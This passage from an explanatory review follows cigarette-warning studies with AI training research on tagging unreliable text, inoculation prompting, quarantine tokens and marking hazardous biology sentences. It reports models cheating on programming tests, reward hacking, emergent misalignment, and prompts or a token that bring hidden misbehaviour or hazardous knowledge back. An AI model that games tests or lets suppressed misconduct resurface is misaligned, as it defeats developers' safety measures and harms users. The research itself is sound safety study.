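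Bridgland and colleagues found only 12 reports that met their criteria for the preliminary version of their review, published in 2022. Those experiments measured people on a single occasion, so a slight benefit or harm that builds up over years of reading warnings would not have shown up.

One likely reason for the failure is that the warning tells people to brace themselves but not how. Bridgland is now studying whether training people to manage their emotions would help them use the warning. The minibus accident experiment in the previous section had a better result with a warning that explained a specific reasoning mistake, so readers could catch themselves making it.

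### Pictures on cigarette packets

The strongest evidence that warnings can change behavior comes from cigarettes. *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) randomly assigned 2,149 smokers in California and North Carolina to one of two kinds of warning for four weeks. One group's packs had the usual American text on the side. The other group's packs had a picture of a health effect, with a written warning, covering the top half of the front and back. The smokers brought in their own cigarettes every week, and the researchers put the labels on.

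During the trial, 40% of smokers with picture warnings on their packets tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% of those with text warnings (an odds ratio of 1.29, with a confidence interval of 1.09 to 1.54), or about one extra person trying for every 17 smokers. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for a week. This difference, one extra person in every 53, was only just significant. Both effects are small for an individual, but a packet warning costs very little and reaches every smoker in the country.

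The pictures worked by making smokers think more often about facts they already knew, not by persuading them that smoking was more dangerous than they had thought. Both groups rated their likelihood of harm at 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, but smokers with pictures on their packs felt more fear (2.4 against 1.8), thought more about the warning (3.0 against 2.3) and talked about it more often. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Picture warnings on cigarette packs change behavior because they are upsetting* summarises a later analysis, which attributed the change in behaviour to the pictures being upsetting and memorable.

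The trial compared two complete designs, so it can't separate the effect of the picture from that of the label's size and position. The smokers also reported their own attempts to quit, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear.

Other research doesn't settle how much pictures change smoking itself. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) had already combined 37 studies with 33,613 participants. Pictures did better than text on 20 of 25 measures, mostly of attention, feelings and intentions. Only one of those experiments, with 56 participants, measured smoking, and it found no change. A later experiment with 202 participants also found none.

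Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions*, followed 357 daily smokers who were not ready to quit. For three months, they bought their cigarettes in ordinary packets, plain packets or packets with Australian warning pictures, such as a gangrenous foot. Smokers with the pictures enjoyed their cigarettes less and thought more about quitting, but they did not quit or cut down more than the others. At the end, 5.5% of the smokers with the pictures had not smoked for 30 days, compared with 4.7% of those with ordinary packets. Consumption fell by about two cigarettes a day in both groups, and saliva tests for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, showed no difference.

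The two trials' results are compatible. Only 16 people in the later trial stopped smoking, which is too few to rule out an improvement as large as the one in 2016. Many of its participants also bought a large share of their cigarettes elsewhere, in packets without the pictures. A real limit on warnings could also explain the later result, since the participants had no plans to quit and warnings may mainly help people who already want to.

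### What separates success from failure

These studies differ in many ways, and their outcomes range from jurors' verdicts to thefts of wood, so comparisons between them are only suggestive. Experiments that changed one feature of a label and kept the rest the same are safer to rely on, but there are few of them.

The mock jurors were told to disregard evidence in every case, but whether they obeyed depended on why they were told to. The reason also has to matter to the reader. A symbol for violence gives a reason to avoid a game, and it slightly put off younger children in Gosselt and colleagues' experiment. In other experiments, the same reason seems to have attracted people who liked violence.

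The park signs are weaker evidence that a label should not present bad behaviour as common. The most effective sign asked people not to take the wood and did not mention past thefts. It did significantly better than the sign that asked visitors to leave the wood where it was, perhaps because people pay more attention to a prohibition.

The evidence is less clear on whether a label has to offer an alternative. Brewer and colleagues removed a quitting service's phone number from their pictures because tobacco companies had challenged it in court, and the pictures still worked, though the researchers suspect the number would have increased the effect. Someone who leaves a piece of wood on the ground or puts a cigarette back in the packet doesn't need to do anything else, but people explaining a warehouse fire need another answer, which is probably why a replacement helped so much in those experiments.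 A language model also needs an alternative, because it always has to write something next. If its training data contain only the harmful reply to a dangerous question, with a warning attached, the model has no example of a better reply.

Cigarette warnings probably work partly because of their timing. A pack-a-day smoker may see the label about 600 times a month, each time while deciding whether to smoke. But good timing isn't enough, since age labels are also visible when a child chooses a game. Training tags usually lack this advantage because they are absent when someone later asks the model a question, unless the developer adds one to the prompt.

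## Can a model learn to discount text marked as unreliable?

A model can learn to absorb less from text tagged as unreliable, at least in experiments on artificial data. The tag works during training, so later questions don't need to include it. The tags had no meaning at first, and models learned to treat them differently because other training documents agreed with the text under one tag and contradicted the text under another.

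Next-token training alone doesn't reliably separate truth from falsehood. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced the data would give half of its probability to the correct solutions. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solutions 59%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, models of four sizes gave the correct solutions between 43.5% and 48.8%, and part of the shortfall arose because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Correct solutions were favored over one false rule of a different kind, but a model will often need some other sign, such as a tag, to learn less from a consistent falsehood.

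### From a definition to a test question

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each person's name with a random alias such as "xyz". Some training documents were definitions, which consisted of a tag, an alias and a name. There were two tags, both random strings of six characters. Other documents contained a question about an alias, such as when the person was born or what they did, followed by the answer.

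In the first stage of training, the answers always matched the definitions under one tag and never matched those under the other. The second stage introduced new people, with definitions under both tags but no questions or answers. The table shows four aliases from the researchers' illustration.

| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, definition | xyz is Cleopatra | abc is Socrates |
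| First stage, answers | xyz was a queen | abc lived in the UK |
| Second stage, definition | bgn is Darwin | qwe is Curie |
| Second stage, answers | None | None |
| Test question | What did bgn do? | What did qwe do? |

In the second stage, the model reads that the alias "qwe" is Curie, and it sees no question about qwe until the test. If it has absorbed the definition, it can use what it learned about Marie Curie in pretraining to answer "Scientist". In the illustration it answers "King" instead. The definition was correct by the standard of the test, as were all the definitions in the second stage, so the model's only reason to discount it was the tag's record in the first stage.

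Across 20 runs, each with new aliases and tags, the model answered more questions correctly about people defined under the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning because the model learned something about how to learn from ordinary next-token training, without an algorithm designed for it.

The model's loss on the definitions was practically the same under both tags, so it had learned to write "qwe Curie" after the unreliable tag about as well as "bgn Darwin" after the reliable one. The tag did change how much the model used a definition elsewhere.

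### How strong the effect is

The researchers describe the difference as small but statistically significant. It was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias than when they asked about the person's life.

The false definitions also misled the model somewhat, although five training answers about each person contradicted them. In the first stage, the model did slightly worse on questions about people with false definitions than on questions about people with no definition. The researchers think that the alias and the name appearing side by side was probably enough for the model to link them.

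They also made the tags less dependable by varying the share of reliable-tag definitions that were true, with an equal share of unreliable-tag definitions being false. At 50%, the tags carried no information, and the model treated them alike. The difference in treatment grew as the share rose. At 95%, the model absorbed false definitions under the reliable tag more than true definitions under the unreliable one, even though the training answers showed which definitions were true.

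A third tag appeared only in the second stage. When asked directly for names, the model unexpectedly did better on definitions under this tag than on those under the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages into one, so it is unclear whether a tag with a good record influences the model more than a tag with no record. Comparing the unreliable tag with untagged text would be more useful to a developer who tags harmful text, but the experiment did not include untagged definitions.

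The effect was clear only when the person's name came last in the definition. When the name came before the alias, the model learned little from the definitions under either tag, which fits an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". When the tag came after both the alias and the name, the effect was weaker on ordinary questions and absent when the researchers asked for names.

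Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion weights and grew with size. This may be partly because the test depends on prior knowledge. Detecting that an answer contradicts "abc is Socrates" requires some information about Socrates. A far smaller model trained from scratch showed a weak version of the effect on a simpler task that used numbers instead of people. The researchers also found the effect in Llama 2 7B and in an image classifier, but their results for T5-3B, a language model with a different design, were unclear.

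### Two possible mechanisms

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. The first is gradient alignment. A gradient is a list of numbers that shows how the loss would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. Suppose $g_D$ is the gradient for a definition and $g_Q$ the gradient for a question and its answer. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the definition then changes the loss on the question to about

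$$L_Q(\theta - \eta\, g_D) \;\approx\; L_Q(\theta) - \eta\, g_D \cdot g_Q$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights before the step. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can learn the definition without getting any better at the question.

The first stage may have aligned the gradients for definitions under the reliable tag with those for the matching questions, because learning that xyz is Cleopatra helps to predict that xyz was a queen. For the unreliable tag, the same alignment would have made the training answers harder to predict. The researchers measured the gradients for second-stage definitions before the model trained on them, and those under the reliable tag were indeed better aligned with the gradients for the matching questions.

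The cause of the alignment is less clear. Theory suggests that training on small batches of documents favours aligned gradients, and the effect weakened as batches grew, almost disappearing when each step used all the data. But the model also learned less overall with large batches, which might explain the weaker effect instead.

The second explanation is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions from the two tags in slightly different ways and learn to use only the reliable ones when it answers. It would then store new definitions with older ones under the same tag, and use or ignore them accordingly.

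To test this, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's activations while it read a question about an alias. The classifiers could not identify which tag had introduced the alias, so the model probably wasn't retrieving the tag and using it to discount the definition. Unlike in the sleeper effect, the discount remained even though the classifiers could not detect the tag. When the tag came between the alias and the name, however, the classifiers could identify it. The model could also use a simpler kind of selective retrieval and retrieve only from where reliable definitions are stored.

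Later work shows that a model's activations can record when it learned a fact. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of aliases, one after another. Using only the activations, a classifier could tell aliases in the first set from those in the last with about 90% accuracy. After 30 more training passes through all the data mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment didn't involve reliability, but a record of when the model learned something could support selective retrieval, as a record of its source could.

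The two mechanisms would have different consequences for harmful text. With selective retrieval, the model stores the material but doesn't use it, so a different prompt or further training might make the model use it. With gradient alignment, the model may never have connected the material to its other behaviour, though it could still reproduce the tagged text.

Tags that meant something like "this is true" and "this is false" from the start had less effect than random strings with a record of reliability. When the researchers skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as tags, the model distinguished them when asked for a name but not when asked about the person's life. The random strings had affected both kinds of question. This seems to count against another reading, that the random strings had come to mean "this is true" and "this is false".

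### Named sources and larger models

The effect also appears with sources named in plain English and in a much larger model. *Taken out of context* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions without a source, which agreed with one outlet or the other. The study then tested the model on what the other 20 chatbots did.

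| Share of unsourced descriptions that agreed with TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model strongly favoured the better source even when that source was right only 75% of the time. This makes sense when a model must give a single answer, because the better source is always the better guess. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets such results as inference to an explanation, in which the model treats a source's reliability as a hypothesis that explains other documents it has seen.

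These results are larger than those for Pythia, but the experiments differ in two ways. GPT-3 learned everything in one stage, so the sourced and unsourced descriptions could have interacted during training. It also had to choose between two conflicting descriptions, while each alias in the Pythia experiment had only one definition.

In more natural documents, a source's apparent credibility has made little difference. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents such as news articles and academic papers that supported a false claim. They rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, plausible invented ones, or none. Belief in the claim was about the same in each case. Replacing technical terms with everyday language lowered belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain. It mattered much more whether the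 documents were consistent with each other and stated the claim directly.

This doesn't contradict the experiments with tags. Slocum and colleagues didn't first train the model on examples in which one kind of source proved right and another wrong, and none of their versions attributed the claim to a source that readers would distrust. Still, their result suggests that a model won't necessarily discount a claim because its source looks weak, especially when thousands of documents repeat it.

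A tag can also affect how much a model learns from the rest of its data. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), models trained from scratch on artificial biographies. One eighth of the text covered people whose biographies appeared 100 times each, and the rest covered so many people that the models rarely saw the same one twice. This junk reduced the knowledge the models stored about the first group by as much as a factor of 20. With a special token in front of each useful biography, the loss was only a factor of two, and it disappeared when the useful biographies appeared 300 times each. The models learned from the training data that the token marked text worth learning, and tagging the junk instead also worked. However, the useful text in this experiment was defined by how often it was repeated, not by whether it was true. Harmful web text is often repetitive too, and highly repetitive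 junk did not reduce what the models learned even without tags.

### Trust in a tag can go too far

Once a model has learned to rely on a tag, it may follow the tag even when better evidence contradicts it. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on multiple-choice questions in which the tag "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option. When they moved the tag to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time. A nonsense word, "Florp", worked as well as "Reward". Without the tag, the models still answered 72–78% of the questions correctly, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the problem.

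The mark's influence depended on how often it had been right in training. On a set of science questions, one model followed a misplaced mark 94.6% of the time if the mark had always been right in training, and 5.3% of the time if it had been right half the time. Telling models to ignore the mark barely helped. These tests measure how much a model relies on a tag in the prompt, not how much it absorbed from tagged training text. The results are still consistent with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' finding that a reliable tag can outweigh direct evidence.

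A model may also keep relying on a source to the same degree after the source's reliability changes. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), small models learned to use task descriptions that were right 90%, 99% or 100% of the time. When the reliability changed at test time, the models still weighted descriptions by their reliability in training, because nothing in the descriptions showed the change.

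Without training of this kind, models are inconsistent in how they weigh the sources in a prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that false claims influence models' answers more when they come from more credible sources. But in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt described the predictor as right 0% of the time, which is a reason to avoid its answer. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for judging sources, suggests that such weaknesses are unsurprising because models usually pretrain on text without metadata and have to tell sources apart by style. It proposes training with metadata, such as the web addresses discussed earlier.

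### What harm tags would need

The experiments with aliases suggest that tagging harmful text won't make a model discount it unless other documents provide evidence that the tagged text is unreliable. Dangerous medical advice is the harmful text most like the false definitions, because accurate medical text contradicts it. If a tag regularly appeared on such advice, a model might learn to rely less on new advice with the same tag.

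Correct instructions for growing a pathogen, by contrast, agree with the rest of the biology in the training data, so a model that judges tagged text by whether other documents support it could learn to treat them as reliable. Insults make few claims that another document could contradict, and insecure code usually runs despite its vulnerabilities.

Marking text as unreliable may also affect a model's conduct differently from its factual knowledge. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model could say who an alias stood for or answer questions about that person. *Taken out of context* tested only whether GPT-3 could recall what a chatbot was supposed to do. It also tried having the model behave the way the more reliable source described, but the early results were inconclusive.

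## Can a label confine bad behaviour to a marked context?

Labelling bad training examples can prevent much of the bad behaviour from appearing by default, and the labels that have worked best are instructions to behave badly rather than prohibitions. In inoculation prompting, a developer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to each bad training example, then leaves it out when people use the model. Without the instruction, the model usually behaves much better than one trained on the same examples with no label. But it can still produce the bad behaviour, and prompts that resemble the label can trigger it.

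### Learning one habit and not the other

Two teams published the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish, in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits, which it carried over to unrelated questions. The researchers then put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out of the test. The model now answered in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. Neither combination appeared in the training examples.

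They then used the method against emergent misalignment with three datasets. The first contained insecure code, the second contained answers that exploited the stated grading rules, and the third expressed odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Each dataset made the model give misaligned answers to general questions, and the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated them. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong instruction of this kind reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion weights each.

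The instruction did not stop Tan and colleagues' model from writing insecure code when nobody asked for it, possibly because the instruction described malice in general rather than faulty code. Earlier research had found that training on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment if the users in the training data wanted the code for a security class. Tan and colleagues tested models trained that way and found that they wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the classroom setting. These results are compatible with Enkhbayar's experiment on written warnings, which measured only the code. A label can change the character a model learns without preventing it from learning to write insecure code.

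In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried to block the narrow habit itself in four experiments with small open models.

| Training examples | Unwanted habit | Instruction added in training |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that return only the answer a visible test checks | Cheating on tests | Write code that works only on the given test |
| Restaurant reviews, with high scores only for those that mention ambience | Scoring by topic | Reviews in the ambience category score higher |
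| Praise for users who have solved a mathematics problem correctly | Agreeing with wrong answers too | Behave as if the user's solution is correct |
| Persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit | Abuse | Write a very mean and disrespectful reply |

In all four cases, well-chosen instructions reduced the habit without much loss of the skill the developer wanted. Every solution in one programming dataset was a cheat, yet with two of the four instructions the model solved more problems properly after training than before. It started as a base model, so it probably learned from the cheating examples how to follow instructions and write valid code. Inoculation also worked better than training without a label and adding a safety instruction only when the model was in use.

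The method had a side effect in two of six models, which became more willing to misbehave when a prompt explicitly requested the bad behaviour. Early experiments also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Suppressing a bad answer also doesn't teach a model the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examines the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, and reports that inoculated models rarely went on to give a genuine correction.

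### Which instructions work

The instruction has to describe the behaviour. For insecure code, Tan and colleagues tested the "malicious" instruction and one saying that the model's code often has a subtle error, and both worked. A meaningless string did not work, and neither did a placebo worded much like the second instruction but with no mention of errors. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that unrelated instructions, such as not to write code in C#, did much worse than instructions to cheat.

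They also found a way to choose an instruction before training. A developer gives each candidate to the untrained model, measures how much of the bad behaviour the model produces, and picks the candidate that elicits the most. The correlation between this measure and the protection after training was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for abuse, and 0.57 for both sycophancy and cheating in one of the models.

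The rule has exceptions. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected well against sycophancy, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced the praise but not the agreement with wrong answers. In the programming experiment with the base model, none of the instructions produced cheating before training, although some protected well. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation prompts often fail to elicit harmful advice from the untrained model, perhaps because it refuses. Casting the model as a "villainous and wicked advisor" elicited more harmful advice.

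### Why a request leaves less to learn

The proposed explanation is that training pushes the model towards each token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If a request for abuse raises $p$ for an abusive word from 0.1 to 0.8, the push towards that word falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Training on the example with the request included should therefore change the model's general behaviour less.

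Wichers and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let $T(M, C)$ be how strongly a model $M$ shows a trait in context $C$. The untrained model is $M_0$, and $C_s$ is a prompt that includes the instruction. The training examples show the trait at strength $T^*$. If training continues until the model matches the examples whenever the instruction is present, the trait changes under ordinary prompts by

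$$k\,\bigl(T^* - T(M_0, C_s)\bigr)$$

The number $k$ is the share of the change that carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it.

Suppose the examples score 90 out of 100 for abuse and the model scores 10 on ordinary prompts before training. The last two columns show its score on those prompts after training, for two values of $k$.

| Instruction in training | Untrained model's score with the instruction | Rise in training | Result if $k = 1$ | Result if $k = 0.5$ |
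|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests abuse | 70 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Unrelated | 10 | 80 | 90 | 50 |
| Forbids abuse | 0 | 90 | 100 | 55 |

On this account, a prohibition is worse than an unrelated instruction. A model told not to be abusive predicts polite words, so training has to change it more to fit the abusive example. A request for abuse helps because it makes the model predict abusive words already, which leaves training much less to change.

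Wichers and colleagues checked the formula on GPT-4.1 mini, using traits such as playfulness and brevity. Across 32 combinations, $k$ was consistently close to 1. The formula also accounts for why a model trained on answers that were both empathetic and playful, with an instruction to be playful, learned neither trait. Playful answers tend to be warm, so the instruction had already elicited some of the empathy the researchers wanted the model to learn.

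In a discussion of the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, one member of the project describes changing their mind about why the technique works. The original theory was that a model told to cheat is obeying when it cheats, so training wouldn't teach it to disobey. The member now thinks the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training has nothing to reinforce. If so, merely permitting the behaviour would protect less than a request that produces it.

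### How much of the effect comes from any label?

The right-hand column of the table shows a second way a label can help. If little of the change carries over to ordinary prompts, even an unrelated label prevents bad behaviour there, because the model ties everything it learned to that label. A developer would not want this, because the useful part of the training would not carry over either.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, looked for this effect in seven experiments based on the two original papers. In some of them, irrelevant instructions, such as a fact about a planet, partly or fully suppressed what the model had learned. A fixed inoculation prompt often suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Rewording the prompt thousands of ways, so that no single phrase marked the training data, usually restored the wanted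 trait, but often restored much of the unwanted one. With insecure code, rewording entirely removed the protection against emergent misalignment.

The pattern wasn't uniform across experiments, and in the one with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant instructions made both habits spread more widely. The researchers ran each condition only once. They conclude that part of the published benefit comes from the mismatch between training and test prompts, and that the size of this part varies by experiment.

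Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found much less of this effect in *Shifting the Gradient*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, on malicious advice and had another model score its answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. Without a label, the trained model scored about 92. Training with three alternating requests for evil lowered the score to about 32, while training with random sentences or neutral instructions left 95–97% of the trait in place. But most of the remaining evil disappeared when the system prompt in the test also differed from the one in training, which suggests the model had partly tied the behaviour to its training context.

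As the explanation predicts, requests for evil lowered the model's loss on the malicious examples during training. They also almost eliminated training's push along the direction in the model's activations associated with evil. But when the researchers removed that part of the training signal by hand, the requests protected just as well as before, so reducing the push can't be the whole mechanism.

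*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that the protection partly persisted even when the inoculation prompt was present in the test. This is harder to explain by association with a label, because if the model had simply tied its misalignment to the prompt, the prompt should have brought the misalignment back in full.

The claim that a request protects better than a prohibition is plausible but has not been tested directly. The main comparisons by Tan's and Wichers's teams use requests, unrelated instructions and no instruction, but they don't pair the same examples with a prohibition. Their results can't safely be compared with Enkhbayar's, because his warnings were inside the answers, where the model learned to write them, while the requests were in the prompt. A fair test would put "write insecure code" and "never write insecure code" in the same position before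 the same examples, and measure both the model's code and its wider behaviour.

### Rewarding bad behaviour that the prompt requested

Reinforcement learning rewards a model that finds a way to cheat on a programming test, and the model may then become misaligned more broadly. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that telling the model during training that such cheating was acceptable helped prevent the broader misalignment.

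General instructions seem to be enough in Anthropic's experiments. In *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, Mallen contrasts these results with those of Wichers and colleagues, whose fine-tuning experiments needed instructions that described the particular cheat. The difference matters in practice because a developer often doesn't know in advance how a model will cheat.

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters learned to exploit a flaw in a programming task almost 100% of the time when the prompt contained an added sentence about passing the test, and almost never otherwise.

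### Teaching the model about a quarantine

A request in ordinary words works because the model already knows what the words mean. Tan and colleagues showed that a developer can also teach a model what a label means. They first trained a model to speak German when the prompt called it Alice and Spanish when the prompt called it Bob. They then trained it further on German answers labelled only "You are Alice", and it still spoke Spanish when called Bob. Without the first stage, the same label did not confine the German to prompts that called the model Alice.

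O'Brien and colleagues tried to build such an association during midtraining, with the new "quarantine" token described earlier. A new token has no competing meanings, and the developer can block the model from writing it. They worked in four steps:

1. They midtrained Nemotron 3 Super, an open base model with 120 billion weights, on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave in quarantine mode and behave well outside it. They mixed in an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text.
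2. They fine-tuned the model on 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mentioned the token.
3. They fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations containing risky medical, financial and sporting advice, under a system prompt that placed the model in quarantine mode.
4. They tested it without the token.

On new questions of the same kind, 21% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 49% for a model without the quarantine documents. On six broader tests, on topics such as deception and the model's goals, the rates were 17% and 41%. The label didn't block everything in the training data, since the model still picked up the style in versions where the risky advice was in German or Shakespearean English.

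Documents that didn't describe unsafe behaviour also produced some of the benefit. In these control documents, quarantine mode made the AI relate every question to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge, or made no difference. The controls lowered misalignment by 9 percentage points on similar questions and 13 points on the broader tests, compared with about 32 and 20 points for documents about unsafe behaviour. Much of the broader protection may therefore come from learning that a special mode exists.

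Ordinary inoculation prompting, with 64 rewordings of a request for dangerous advice, did better on the similar questions and about as well on the broader ones. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward only risky advice, the quarantine documents were more reliable than inoculation prompting, which failed in at least one run. When they also rewarded following formatting rules, inoculation prompting did better. Models with quarantine training had partly learned to associate misbehaviour with the formatting rules, and misbehaved more when a test question included some.

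The method's results also varied with model size. It did not work consistently in a model with 30 billion weights. In one with 550 billion, it improved results on the broader tests but made little difference to risky advice. The researchers had tuned the settings only for the middle-sized model, so poor settings may partly explain the failures.

More documents did not always help either. In a separate series of runs, 10 million tokens had little effect. Misalignment on similar questions was 26% with 300 million tokens, the best result, and 38% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that, beyond a certain amount, models learn the misconduct in the documents better than the restriction attached to it. If that is right, enough labelled examples will begin to teach imitation. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also casts doubt on teaching through documents, reporting that training on synthetic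 documents did not protect models from emergent misalignment caused by cheating.

### Words that resemble the token

O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether the token alone controlled the behaviour. They left out the token and told the model in ordinary words that it was in "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" mode.

| Model and prompt | Misaligned on similar questions | Misaligned on broader tests |
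|---|---|---|
| Quarantine training, ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Quarantine training, "sandbox" mode | 38% | 27% |
| Quarantine training, "simulation" mode | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine training, "quarantine" mode | 51% | 37% |
| No quarantine documents | 49% | 41% |

Using the ordinary word "quarantine" in a prompt cancelled all of the benefit on similar questions and most of it on the broader tests. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, none of these prompts produced more than 2% misaligned answers, so the words alone weren't responsible. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, even telling the model that it was not in quarantine mode often brought out the behaviour.

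The developer can stop users from entering a special token but can't ban every word with a similar meaning. Written instructions have the same weakness. Tan and colleagues could still elicit misalignment from inoculated models with other prompts. The title of their paper first referred to suppressing traits, but the title of the later conference version refers to reducing them. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) concludes that inoculation prompting makes a behaviour less likely by default but doesn't make it inaccessible.

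### Marking hazardous sentences

Lee and colleagues applied the idea to dangerous knowledge, where the aim is a model that can give the answer but doesn't. They started with existing assistant models and continued next-token training on 10,000 passages of general text from Wikipedia and 5,000 biology documents with a special token before each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tuned the models on 2,000 hazardous questions with the token directly before the answer, 500 of the same questions with refusals and no token, and about 7,000 ordinary examples.

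Tan's and Wichers's teams changed only the examples of bad behaviour and relied on the model's existing default. Lee and colleagues went beyond inoculation by using the second stage to train the default they wanted, showing the model how to refuse when the token was absent. We therefore can't tell from their results what effect the token would have had without the refusal training.

The marks had an effect beyond the refusals. When the researchers left the marks out of the first stage but kept the second unchanged, the main model, which has 14 billion weights, answered 36.9% of hazardous multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 17.9% with the marks. The model's internal predictions suggest why. Adding the token made words such as "Cannot" less likely in both versions, but it made words such as "virus" more likely only in the version trained on marked documents. Fine-tuning had taught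 the model to switch refusals on and off according to the token, and the marked documents had linked the token to their subject matter.

Lee and colleagues compared their method with refusal training alone and with two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, which edit a trained model's weights so that it can no longer produce certain knowledge. The first two columns below come from multiple-choice tests, and the last two from hazardous questions that the models answered in their own words.

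| Method | Hazardous questions correct | General and biology questions correct | Hazardous questions refused | Answers with usable hazardous detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% | 0.5% | 45.0% |
| Marks, answers and refusals | 17.9% | 74.2% | 87.9% | 6.9% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% | 94.7% | 3.5% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | 0.4% | 13.8% |
| NPO | 44.8% | 50.3% | 0.0% | 16.9% |

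Refusal training alone was the safest but made the model much less useful for legitimate questions. RMU came close to the marked model on multiple choice. The difference was clearer in free answers, because a model with damaged knowledge gives a wrong answer instead of refusing, and that answer can still contain real procedures or quantities. On the 142 most dangerous questions, 38.7% of RMU's answers contained usable detail, compared with 8.5% of the marked model's.

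The marked model still refused 30.1% of questions from an ordinary virology test when giving free answers, while the original model refused none. The comparison also covers only the removal of knowledge after training. The original model had already learned the biology, so the experiment can't show whether marking is better than deleting hazardous text before pretraining. Lee and colleagues have not yet tried marking from the start.

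The model still has the hazardous knowledge, and the token gives access to it. In the chat format, the model answered 10.1% of hazardous questions correctly without the token and 80.4% when the researchers put it at the start of the reply. They then gave the version that writes free answers another round of refusal training, against prompts designed to trick it. Its accuracy fell to 1.3% without the token but was 43.6% with it, about the same as the original model's. A provider can therefore serve trusted researchers and the public with one model, if only the provider controls the start of each reply. Anyone who downloads the weights can also put the token there, a case that Lee and colleagues exclude from their claims.

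## When does confined behaviour come back?

Confined behaviour comes back when a prompt resembles the text the model learned it from, even if the prompt contains no tag or harmful request. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, and their experiments are the main test of whether suppressed behaviour is gone or only hidden. They studied emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code.

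Their basic test uses eight harmless questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. They asked each question 100 times in its plain form and 100 times with some reminder of the training data, and another model judged the answers.

### Reminders that nobody meant as tags

In the experiment with poisonous fish recipes, described earlier, each question also had a version set at sea. After training on 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry, but never when asked simply how to make quick money. It also did as well as before on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so an ordinary check would have missed this. The behaviour was less confined in GPT-4.1, which misbehaved on several of the plain questions after training on only 10% poisonous recipes.

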